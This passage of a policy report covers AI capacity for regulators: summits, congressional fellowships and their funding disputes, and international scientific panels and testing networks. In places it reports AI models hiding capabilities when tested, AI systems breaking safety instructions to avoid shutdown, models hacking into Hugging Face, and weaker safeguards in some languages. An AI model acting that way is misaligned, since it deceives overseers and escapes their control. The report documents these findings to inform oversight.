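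Much of the brief is about adoption. The panel says countries don't have to build frontier models to benefit from AI, because they can use existing systems, adapt open models or develop smaller ones for particular tasks. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks countries can avoid many risks this way, provided that frontier models have effective safeguards before and during use.

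This is sound advice about the risks of a country's own AI systems, but it does little about the risks of other people's systems. A government that uses only a small model to diagnose crop diseases is still exposed if a criminal abroad uses a frontier model to attack its banks, and the government can't itself put safeguards on that frontier model.

The brief's findings on language bear most directly on frontier risk. The panel reports that AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. Countries can check for both problems with tests written by native speakers. A regulator in a small country would not need a large budget or access to the company's secrets to find a weakness that the developer had missed, and could then give the developer information instead of only receiving it. It would still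 need someone who knew which dangerous questions to ask.

### The Bridgetown call for funding

The panel published its brief just before a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, on the need for the summit. Gill said many countries lack the capacity to test models developed elsewhere or to prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to such incidents, while low-income countries have six. Only a small part of this gap is due to there being roughly three times as many high-income countries. The counts also don't measure the quality of the teams.

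Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley told the summit that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems could not protect its people, according to the Chinese news agency report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). She also wanted models to be sold only on the condition that buyers could cut them off in an emergency. To use that power well, a government would need someone who could tell a real emergency from an ordinary fault.

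Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies work together on regional pools of specialised chips, so that every country can access a basic level of computing power.

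Frontier risk featured more in the discussion than in the funding request. Participants wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But "AI capacity" could mean anything from a chatbot for farmers to a laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities. Shared chips could serve both purposes, though a regulator that wanted to test open models on them would have to compete for time with universities and start-ups.

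The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed elements, including common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support to help every country apply them. These elements are closer to what a regulator of frontier AI needs. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building and wants countries to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions.

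Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI. If the IMF's experience is a guide, countries with the fewest specialists will get the least from a standard course. They may need a resident adviser, or a regional centre that several small countries share, before they can make much use of a common method for testing models.

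Who pays could also affect what officials learn. In a video message to the summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that in some ways AI was moving faster than safety, but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. Microsoft, which sells AI, would benefit from that spread. Companies can be useful funders, but a course that a company pays for is more likely to teach officials how to use its products than how to find fault with them. A pooled fund in which donors have no say over the syllabus would reduce this risk.

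The call is not binding, and nobody has yet trained an official with the money it asks for. The Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer could compare a country's use of CFCs before and after it helped. Many of the IMF's projects lacked such a baseline. A fund for AI regulators would have to create one, for instance by having each regulator's staff review the same safety report before the first course.

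## Fellowship programmes: placement records and interview studies

A donor can also pay for a scientist to work inside a government office for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed fellows in the US government since 1973. TechCongress has sent technologists to Congress for about a decade, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed specialists in AI and biotechnology since 2022. These programmes count how many fellows find a host and how many stay in policy work afterwards. Their evidence about what fellows change comes mostly from interviews with the fellows and the people they worked for.

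### From application to placement

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications to its 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Those selected train remotely and part-time from January to March while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in technology policy.

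In April and May, fellows approach organisations that might host them. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, but fellows and hosts choose each other. Most fellows receive several offers. They start work around the summer. Junior fellows stay for six months and others for a year, and some stay for a second term.

Horizon pays the fellows, and the host directs and supervises their work. Base pay for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 it was $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary.

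The training lasts a few weeks and covers government rather than AI, because fellows are expected to bring the technical knowledge with them. California's state programme similarly starts with a one-month crash course, according to an advertisement by its organiser, CCST.

Other programmes divide the costs differently. USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency, paid for its AAAS fellows, while a contractor employed them and AAAS selected them and ran their professional development. When an agency spends its own budget on a fellow, that is better evidence that it values the help than when an office accepts a free one. AAAS's *Who We Are* gives an annual budget of more than $16 million for over 250 fellows, or roughly $64,000 each. That is too little to pay all of them as experienced scientists, so host agencies probably cover many of the salaries, as USAID did.

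### Ten TechCongress fellows and seven supervisors

The most detailed study of what fellows do is Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018). Shorr, an outside consultant, interviewed ten TechCongress fellows: both members of the first class, three from the second and five who were serving at the time. Shorr also interviewed seven senior staff, four Democrats and three Republicans, who had supervised eight of those fellows.

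Seven fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six on hearings and five on meetings with visitors. Three had worked on roundtables and three on internal memos or reports. Only two had worked on bills. Four other tasks were each mentioned by one fellow: a resolution, an amendment, commissioning studies and finding information quickly for colleagues.

The number for bills is low partly because Shorr interviewed the five current fellows in about their third month, and a bill can take years. But the low number also suggests that counting bills, which is easiest for an outsider, would miss most of what fellows do.

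Fellows seemed especially useful in private meetings. Lobbyists and company representatives visit some committee offices almost continuously, and both fellows and supervisors said it helped to have someone in the room who could tell when a technical claim was wrong. Regulators need the same ability. Shorr didn't count how many false claims the fellows caught or find out what the offices did about them.

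A few results are more concrete. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. A second fellow phoned other congressional offices that were promoting technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to stop. These calls could be very valuable or quite harmful, depending on whether the fellow was right about the proposals.

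The fellows disagreed about how much technical knowledge mattered. One of those with the most policy experience credited success in Congress to being "an activist more than a technologist". Another had clashed with two other fellows over a subject he knew well, and had become more careful about issues outside his own field. An office without specialists can't easily tell when its fellow is working outside their field.

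Shorr writes that, unlike a typical evaluation, the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, had chosen many of the questions, and suggestions for improving the organisation went into a separate confidential report. Shorr nevertheless calls the programme's overall success "clearly evident", citing its placements, its reputation, its satisfied participants and the two fellows hired by their host offices. Both were among the ten interviewees. The study is good evidence of how fellows spend their time but weak evidence that they improved Congress's decisions.

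TechCongress has grown considerably since then. Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, counts nearly 140 placements since 2015, including 15 in January 2026. The total is not limited to AI specialists, since the programme at first looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds but later accepted journalists and economists too. In 2026 it also tried out new tracks in climate, space, criminal justice and digital services.

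### Fellows at USAID and in the states

USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 AAAS fellows. AAAS and the contractor that employed the fellows collected progress reports from the fellows and their mentors and visited each of them once a year for about an hour. The mentor spoke privately with the AAAS manager for ten to fifteen minutes of the visit. The manager asked whether the mentor agreed that the fellow's scientific input was evident in the office's work, and asked the same about policy input.

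These questions are more useful than whether the mentor was satisfied, which the manager also asked. But the mentor was answering someone who might supply the office's next fellow, and did not have to identify anything that had changed. The report concludes that the fellows gave "exceptional support". To test this, the manager could have asked the mentor for one document that would have been different without the fellow, and shown it to an outside specialist.

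State governments have fewer specialists than the federal government, so a fellow might make more difference there. Only about 4% of American state legislators trained as scientists, engineers or health professionals. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* (Jones, Kaye and Fineberg, 2025) describes programmes in seven states. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and others support these programmes. Fellows analyse bills, organise hearings and summarise research. In Missouri and West Virginia they also write short notes on subjects that legislators request. An evaluator could compare these notes with the bills that followed, which isn't possible with private conversations.

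More than half of the alumni of these state programmes took jobs with the legislature or a state agency, and nearly 90% have careers that include some science policy. These figures are impressive, but they come from people who are helping to build a national network of such programmes. They also cover only the fellows' careers, not what the legislatures did.

### How few fellows reach a regulator

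TechCongress places fellows only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* lists ten of the 2026 fellows in members' offices and five on committees. Nine of the 15 have AI in their job descriptions, often alongside subjects such as energy, jobs or national security. None of the descriptions mentions testing AI models.

AAAS sends most of its fellows to the executive branch, which includes the federal agencies. Of the 148 in its 2025–26 class, 102 went there and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Six of the 38 belonged to a special AI group. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that AAAS was again recruiting for an AI cohort in Congress for 2026–27.

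Few of those 102 fellows obviously work for regulators. The hosts listed in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* (2026) are mainly research bodies, such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, and large departments, such as Defense and Veterans Affairs. The list doesn't show exactly how many fellows work for regulators, because some of the departments on it contain regulators. The health department, for example, includes the agency that approves medicines. The list also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US government's AI testing centre but mostly writes voluntary standards.

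The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in Congress, executive agencies and think tanks, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks. According to a Horizon job advertisement, it has made more than 80 placements since 2022, and 35 more fellows are due in 2026. One past fellow clearly worked for a regulator of part of the AI industry. This data scientist joined the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips, and studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks.

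| Programme | Recent intake | Where fellows work | Fellows at regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | Congress | None |
| AAAS | 148 in 2025–26 | 102 in the executive branch, 38 in Congress, 8 elsewhere | Probably few; no breakdown by agency in the release |
| Horizon | 35 in 2026 | Congress, executive branch, think tanks | At least one in an earlier class |
| California | 15 a year | Legislature and executive branch | Possible, through state agencies |

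Some state fellows may work closer to regulation. Rockefeller Institute's *NYS Science Policy Fellowship* places scientists in New York's executive agencies as well as its legislature. North Carolina Sea Grant's *2026 STEM Policy Fellows Begin NC Service* reports that seven fellows are serving in six state offices. Neither programme is specifically about AI.

The United States has no federal agency whose main job is to regulate frontier AI, which helps explain why AI fellows go elsewhere. Regulators are also harder to join. AAAS notes that its class size changes in the first months partly because security clearances take different lengths of time. A regulator would also have the problem of showing a developer's confidential safety report to someone who might work for a competitor the next year. Horizon has begun to address the delay with a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places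 experienced people in executive offices as soon as possible.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 74 people in its three-month fellowship, split between London and Washington. GovAI, a British research organisation, trains the fellows itself rather than placing them in government, so the fellowship is a way into the field. In 2025, alumni of its programmes went on to the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Senate, but also to Google DeepMind.

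The European Commission instead borrows officials from national governments, which continue to pay them. This brings in public servants more easily than engineers from companies. In poorer countries, the closest equivalent to a fellow is the IMF's resident adviser, who also works inside an authority on outside funding but comes as a visiting expert rather than a possible recruit. The placement and retention figures above are all American, and a country with fewer specialists or stricter hiring rules might get quite different results.

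Even in the United States, fellows are few compared with the staff they are meant to supplement. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* reports that 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left between December 2024 and the end of 2025, about 68 for every member of the latest AAAS class. Zwetsloot himself told the Chronicle that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs its own permanent expertise.

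### The dispute over donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised for Fortune in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had such a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

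Critics make two charges. The first is that donors who fear a catastrophe are using fellows to draw Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from the harm AI already does. The second is that the AI industry is placing its own people where they can write the rules that govern it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the second charge in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, calling the arrangement a conflict of interest.

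Open Philanthropy's record gives some support to both charges. It is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement in which many people believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But the charges partly conflict, because many effective altruists support export controls on advanced chips, which reduce American chipmakers' sales.

Open Philanthropy incubated the Horizon fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon says it has many donors of differing views, but this is hard to check from tax filings. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program as the largest grants for 2024. Both organisations pass on money for individual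 donors, whom the list doesn't name.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views. Zwetsloot says it refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. Hosts decide what the fellows work on. The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices among the hosts. Asked about fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot said some former employees are quite critical of those companies.

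There is very little evidence about what the fellows believe. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are sceptical. Some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation. This shows that Horizon doesn't enforce a single opinion, but a friendly source and a few essays aren't enough to establish what most of the more than 80 fellows think.

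A programme can also attract a skewed group without screening anyone. An effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", so people who already worry about such risks are probably more likely to hear of it. University careers services advertise it too, which should broaden the applicant pool. Horizon could settle much of the question by publishing an anonymous survey of applicants' and fellows' views.

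There is also little evidence that fellows influence legislation. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office didn't answer the Examiner's question about whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The sequence of events is weak evidence of influence, because a senator worried about China might both want an expert on chips and propose a bill about them.

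Donors can have some influence without giving fellows instructions. By paying for experts in AI and biotechnology, a foundation makes it cheaper for Congress to work on those subjects than on others, such as AI in hiring. Horizon's rule about donors doesn't prevent this. This kind of funding isn't unusual, though. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation pays for medical professionals to work in Congress, and Moore modelled TechCongress on that programme, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

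Donor-funded fellows are best compared with the other advice available to Congress, which lacks its own neutral experts. Lazzaro notes that five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. An office that gives up its fellow may hear more from these companies. A fellow with strong views can still recognise a bad technical argument, which helps the office as long as it knows who funds the fellow and where the fellow's opinions come from.

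Several funders with opposing views would be better than one, for the same reason that Krishna and Morgan give for consulting experts with opposed biases. The market-oriented R Street Institute offers existing congressional staff a six-week course, the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, and says openly that the course teaches the institute's own perspective. But programmes that look separate may share funding. Horizon, for example, has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

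Some senators have considered formal checks. An AI bill on the Senate Commerce Committee's website has a section headed "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows". It would be simpler for each host to publish its fellows' names, funders, previous employers and subjects of work.

The public record shows that a few donors have helped decide which kinds of expertise Congress can get free of charge. It doesn't show that fellows moved their hosts towards the donors' positions, but nobody has measured this well enough to rule it out.

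### What placement and retention rates measure

Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host. This shows that offices want the fellows, but not necessarily for their technical expertise. An overstretched office has little reason to refuse a capable full-time worker whom somebody else pays, and it might welcome a good lawyer just as much.

Retention rates depend heavily on how retention is defined. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for potential donors, found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's latest figure is over 90%, for full-time work in "policy and government", which seems to include think tanks. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of 130 fellows (27%) became full-time congressional staff. This measure is much narrower, so TechCongress may be just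 as successful. Under the broadest definition, a fellow who leaves a regulator to write about AI at a think tank counts as retained, even though the regulator has lost its expert.

Programmes also select people who are likely to stay in government, which is the result they later report. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon has to choose people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Such people might have entered government anyway. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to do so. This is some evidence that the programme helped, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about its effect on careers. A programme could learn more about its effect by tracking the finalists it narrowly rejected. If 80% of them were also in policy jobs three years later, a 90% retention rate among fellows would be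 much weaker evidence that the programme made a difference.

Retention is some evidence of whether TechCongress is achieving its own aim, which is to persuade Congress to hire technologists permanently. It would also help to know whether offices that hired a fellow replaced them with another technologist when they left. Even a permanent job gives a former fellow only the opportunity to influence decisions, and they may spend years advising a legislator who has already made up their mind.

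### A lottery among hosts

A fair comparison would be between offices, because fellows are supposed to improve the decisions offices make. Jones, Kaye and Fineberg report that demand for fellows exceeds supply in every state, so programmes could choose host offices by lottery, as the IMF could with its courses.

Suppose 120 legislative offices and agencies ask for help with AI, and the programmes have 40 technical fellows. The organisers could sort the offices into groups of three with similar staff and responsibilities. In each group, one office chosen at random may recruit a technical fellow, another gets an equally well-paid generalist, and the third waits a year. An extra staff member would probably improve any office's work, so the organisers need the comparison with generalists to tell whether technical knowledge made the difference.

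Fellows could still choose among the 40 winning offices. The evaluators would have to include all 40 in the results, even those that attracted no fellow, because the offices fellows prefer are probably better run. They would also have to check whether any of the waiting offices had found a fellow through another programme.

Permanent staff in each office would review a safety report with planted flaws before the lottery and again a year later, without the fellow's help. A third test six months after the fellow left would show whether the staff had learned anything or had only relied on the fellow's expertise.

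The evaluators should also look at real decisions. They could collect the offices' draft rules, information requests and letters to companies, remove the names, and ask outside specialists whether each document demanded evidence that could prove the company wrong. They could then trace which technical objections led an office to change a draft or refuse a company's request. More letters or longer rules wouldn't count as success.

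With 40 offices in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between any two groups. If scores before and after had a correlation of 0.6, using the first test as a baseline would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.5. This is still fairly large, so the organisers would probably need to combine several states or years to detect smaller effects.

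The same trial could test whether donors influence offices through the fellows they fund. Before the trial, evaluators would record each office's position on a few contested questions, such as whether to license AI developers. They would then randomly assign fellows from programmes with different funders. If offices moved towards the views of their fellow's funder, the critics would have a strong case. A general change of opinion among all the offices with technical fellows would be harder to interpret, because they might have changed their views after learning more about the subject.

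A regulator with only one AI safety unit can estimate how much a fellow helps by randomly assigning each developer's report, as it arrives, to permanent staff alone or to permanent staff working with a fellow. Independent specialists would later check all the reports and count the serious flaws that each review had found. Staff would learn some of the fellow's methods and use them on the reports they reviewed alone, so the measured difference would tend to understate how much the fellow had helped.

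## International scientific panels and government AI institutes

Several newer bodies assess frontier AI for many governments at once, whereas a fellow can help only one office at a time. Regulators with no specialists can then at least read what specialists think. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the widest membership. The International AI Safety Report covers fewer subjects than the panel does. A network of government institutes works on testing methods, and an EU scientific panel advises the AI Office directly.

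### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's main task is to write a yearly report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It can also publish shorter briefs on urgent issues, but it can't set rules or prescribe policy.

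More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's AI panel. The Secretary-General put forward 40, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. No nationality may have more than two members, so the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, have two each. This limit doesn't apply to employers, and Tony Oweke counts four members whose main post is at a large US technology firm in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

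In March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

One of the main findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. This clearly describes how information capture starts, although the panel doesn't use that term.

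The panel also found that models may recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The panel is less certain about biology, where studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to engineer dangerous organisms, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It identified over 40 types of governance instrument, and whether they work in practice is rarely measured.

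The panel calls the result an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who wait for solid evidence may get it too late to act. It suggests that national or regional safety institutes and technical staff seconded to regulators may help. Independent evaluators would also need deeper access to closed models.

An official who reads all this should gain a better general understanding of AI, but no inside information about any particular model. Some of the report will also date quickly. It cites an estimate that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to its web page *Preliminary Report*. If the estimate holds, leading systems will by then be able to complete software tasks about three to six times as long as they could in July 2026.

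Briefs are meant to fill the gap. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, the UN panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research. It described how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger and presented their methods as options, not recommendations. To publish quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A second brief, on AI capacity, followed in November.

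### What readers can't see

The UN panel can't demand documents from companies, so its members work mainly from what others have published. Three staff members of the UN University helped draft and edit the preliminary report and answered to the panel on the report's content. Wider consultation with outside experts was planned for afterwards.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. The report doesn't show who disagreed or about what. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. They ask it to publish its method, the level of agreement it requires, and any competing views among members. One of the critics, Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that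 recommended creating such a panel.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the panel's work, but the report doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. It also leaves out the declarations of interest that members must make to the UN. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions aren't evidence of capture. Still, readers can't tell whether any of the four members employed by technology companies worked on the passage about safety testing. Such members may be valuable, as company engineers were on the ozone panels, but it helps to know which passages they influenced.

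Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of relying on developers' evidence while warning against it. This is only partly fair. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for task length, but the panel's report takes its benchmark chart from the research group Epoch AI and cites METR for the growth in task length, and neither is a developer. However, outside researchers can usually test only the models that companies let them use, so their evidence still depends partly on the companies' choices.

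### A second report with the same chair

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the other international assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The UN panel's remit is wider because it also includes AI's opportunities in fields such as health and farming. More than 100 experts, led by Bengio, contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, so governments could comment through their nominees but could not block a finding.

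The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report is at the UK AI Security Institute, which gives the report's writers a link to people who test models. It also means that one government runs the secretariat of an international report.

The UN panel's report cites the 2026 edition for some of its conclusions, including the evidence dilemma and the finding that assurance of a model's safety largely depends on the developer's goodwill. The change since the 2025 edition was the rise of AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a session in February 2026 that agents could now work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, all of which reduces human oversight.

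Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU's panel. A regulator who finds the same warning in all three places should not count it as three independent opinions. The UN panel's agreement still adds weight, because its 39 other members, many from countries without a large AI industry, broadly accepted its report.

### Keeping governments at a distance

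The obvious models for the UN panel are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity equivalent, IPBES, though governments have a much larger role in both. The table follows Oweke's account, except that Tucker and colleagues are the source for the IPCC's line-by-line approval and the United Nations is the source for the absence of UN approval.

| | UN AI panel | IPCC | IPBES |
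|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an assessment cycle | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | Three years |
| Governments' role in the text | None; findings need no UN review or approval | Help to set questions, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Help to set questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
| Rules of procedure | Founding resolution doesn't say how to set them | Decided by a meeting of all member states | Decided by a meeting of all member states |

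Countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the UN panel when they negotiated it. Developing countries wanted governments to guide its administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel that might give governments influence. They compromised on a vague founding resolution.

One reason not to have governments approve a panel's summary is speed. The UN panel published its first report less than four months after it met. It could hardly have done so if 193 countries had to agree on each sentence of a summary. Oweke notes that IPCC approvals have become harder as climate change has become more political. Governments might also weaken the most important findings. The United States and China would both have had reason to soften a sentence saying that safety depends on their companies' goodwill. Civil servants did something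 similar when they summarized the British ozone reports of the 1970s.

But governments are more likely to use a report that answers their own questions, and they find it harder to dismiss a finding they have approved. Their approval can also be informative because, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, an admission tells a listener most when the speaker would have preferred not to make it. If the American and Chinese governments had both accepted that sentence about goodwill, a small regulator could have quoted it to a developer from either country with much more effect.

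The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise before the panel existed in its present form. An advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, which would at least show regulators who had objected. The council could also change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and approve the final text by the same majority if it couldn't reach consensus. No single country could block a finding, though a large coalition could still rewrite one.

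The UN panel lacks rules for how it weighs evidence and when it considers an issue settled. It could publish such rules without giving governments a vote, and still approve every word itself. This would probably help a regulator without specialists more than government approval would. The regulator can't judge the underlying studies, so it needs to know whether a sentence has the support of 40 experts or 25.

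The panel is also not fully independent of the UN's own offices. According to Oweke, governments didn't want to leave the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies because UN bodies compete for money and mandates. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because the office has its own policy aims.

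Governments had to use the reports of the ozone treaty's technology panel in regular reviews of the treaty, so the panel remained relevant despite its distance from governments. The UN's AI panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that can't make or enforce rules, so no government has to decide anything when the report arrives.

### Joint tests by government institutes

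The institutes' network can produce new evidence as well as review it. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). China is not a member, although its companies make many of the best open-weight models.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, they tested one model on two software platforms and compared their methods to learn how much the differences affected the results. Such differences matter to anyone comparing a developer's test with an outsider's. The network published lessons about how to run joint tests and set the model's scores aside.

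In early 2025, government AI institutes led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Automated graders were also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a regulator that plans to save money by having one model grade another may get misleading results.

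The third test, in July 2025, covered agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), also from the Australian department, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The aim was again to improve testing methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute, so the exercise was not designed to show regulators which agents were safe to allow.

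The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The US government has stayed involved in other ways. In early 2026 its standards agency, NIST, published the network's shared conclusions on automated testing in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

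Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a narrower focus on the science of measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping the word "safety" may make it easier for governments with different views of AI risk to keep working together.

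The network separates what its members agree on from what they don't, as the title of the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* indicates. The UN panel's report would be easier to use if it did the same throughout. In July 2026 the network added a best-practice guide to running evaluations, tracking the results and finding faults in the tests (NAAIMES, 2026).

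The European Commission takes part in the joint tests and also enforces the AI Act, so its staff can apply what they learn directly. Other regulators have to read the guidance, and a bank supervisor with no engineers won't be able to debug an evaluation by following a manual. The network's work is therefore most useful to authorities that already have some ability to understand and apply it.

### The EU panel's legal powers

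The European Commission appointed its Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, two months before gaining the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), says the panel will concentrate on those models. Members serve for two years. At least 80% must come from the EU and its close partners, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and no country may have more than three members.

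Most members are academics, and the others work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research groups or civil society. The Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest, so readers can check for conflicts of interest, which readers of the UN panel's report can't do. The Commission chose no current staff of the AI companies, which meant giving up some first-hand knowledge of how those companies work.

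Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel can start a formal process. If it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Office can respond by evaluating the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission decides whether to act in both cases, but the panel can use an alert to raise a specific concern with an authority that has the legal power to investigate it, which neither international report does.

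On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The agenda also included self-improving AI and how well people can monitor what models are doing. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* announces the meeting but doesn't report the members' conclusions or mention any alerts.

Members have signed confidentiality agreements, which should make it easier for the Office to show them a developer's files. But confidentiality also makes the panel's influence hard to measure. If the Office opened an investigation after a private warning from the panel, outsiders might learn about the investigation but not the warning.

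### Signs that regulators use the work

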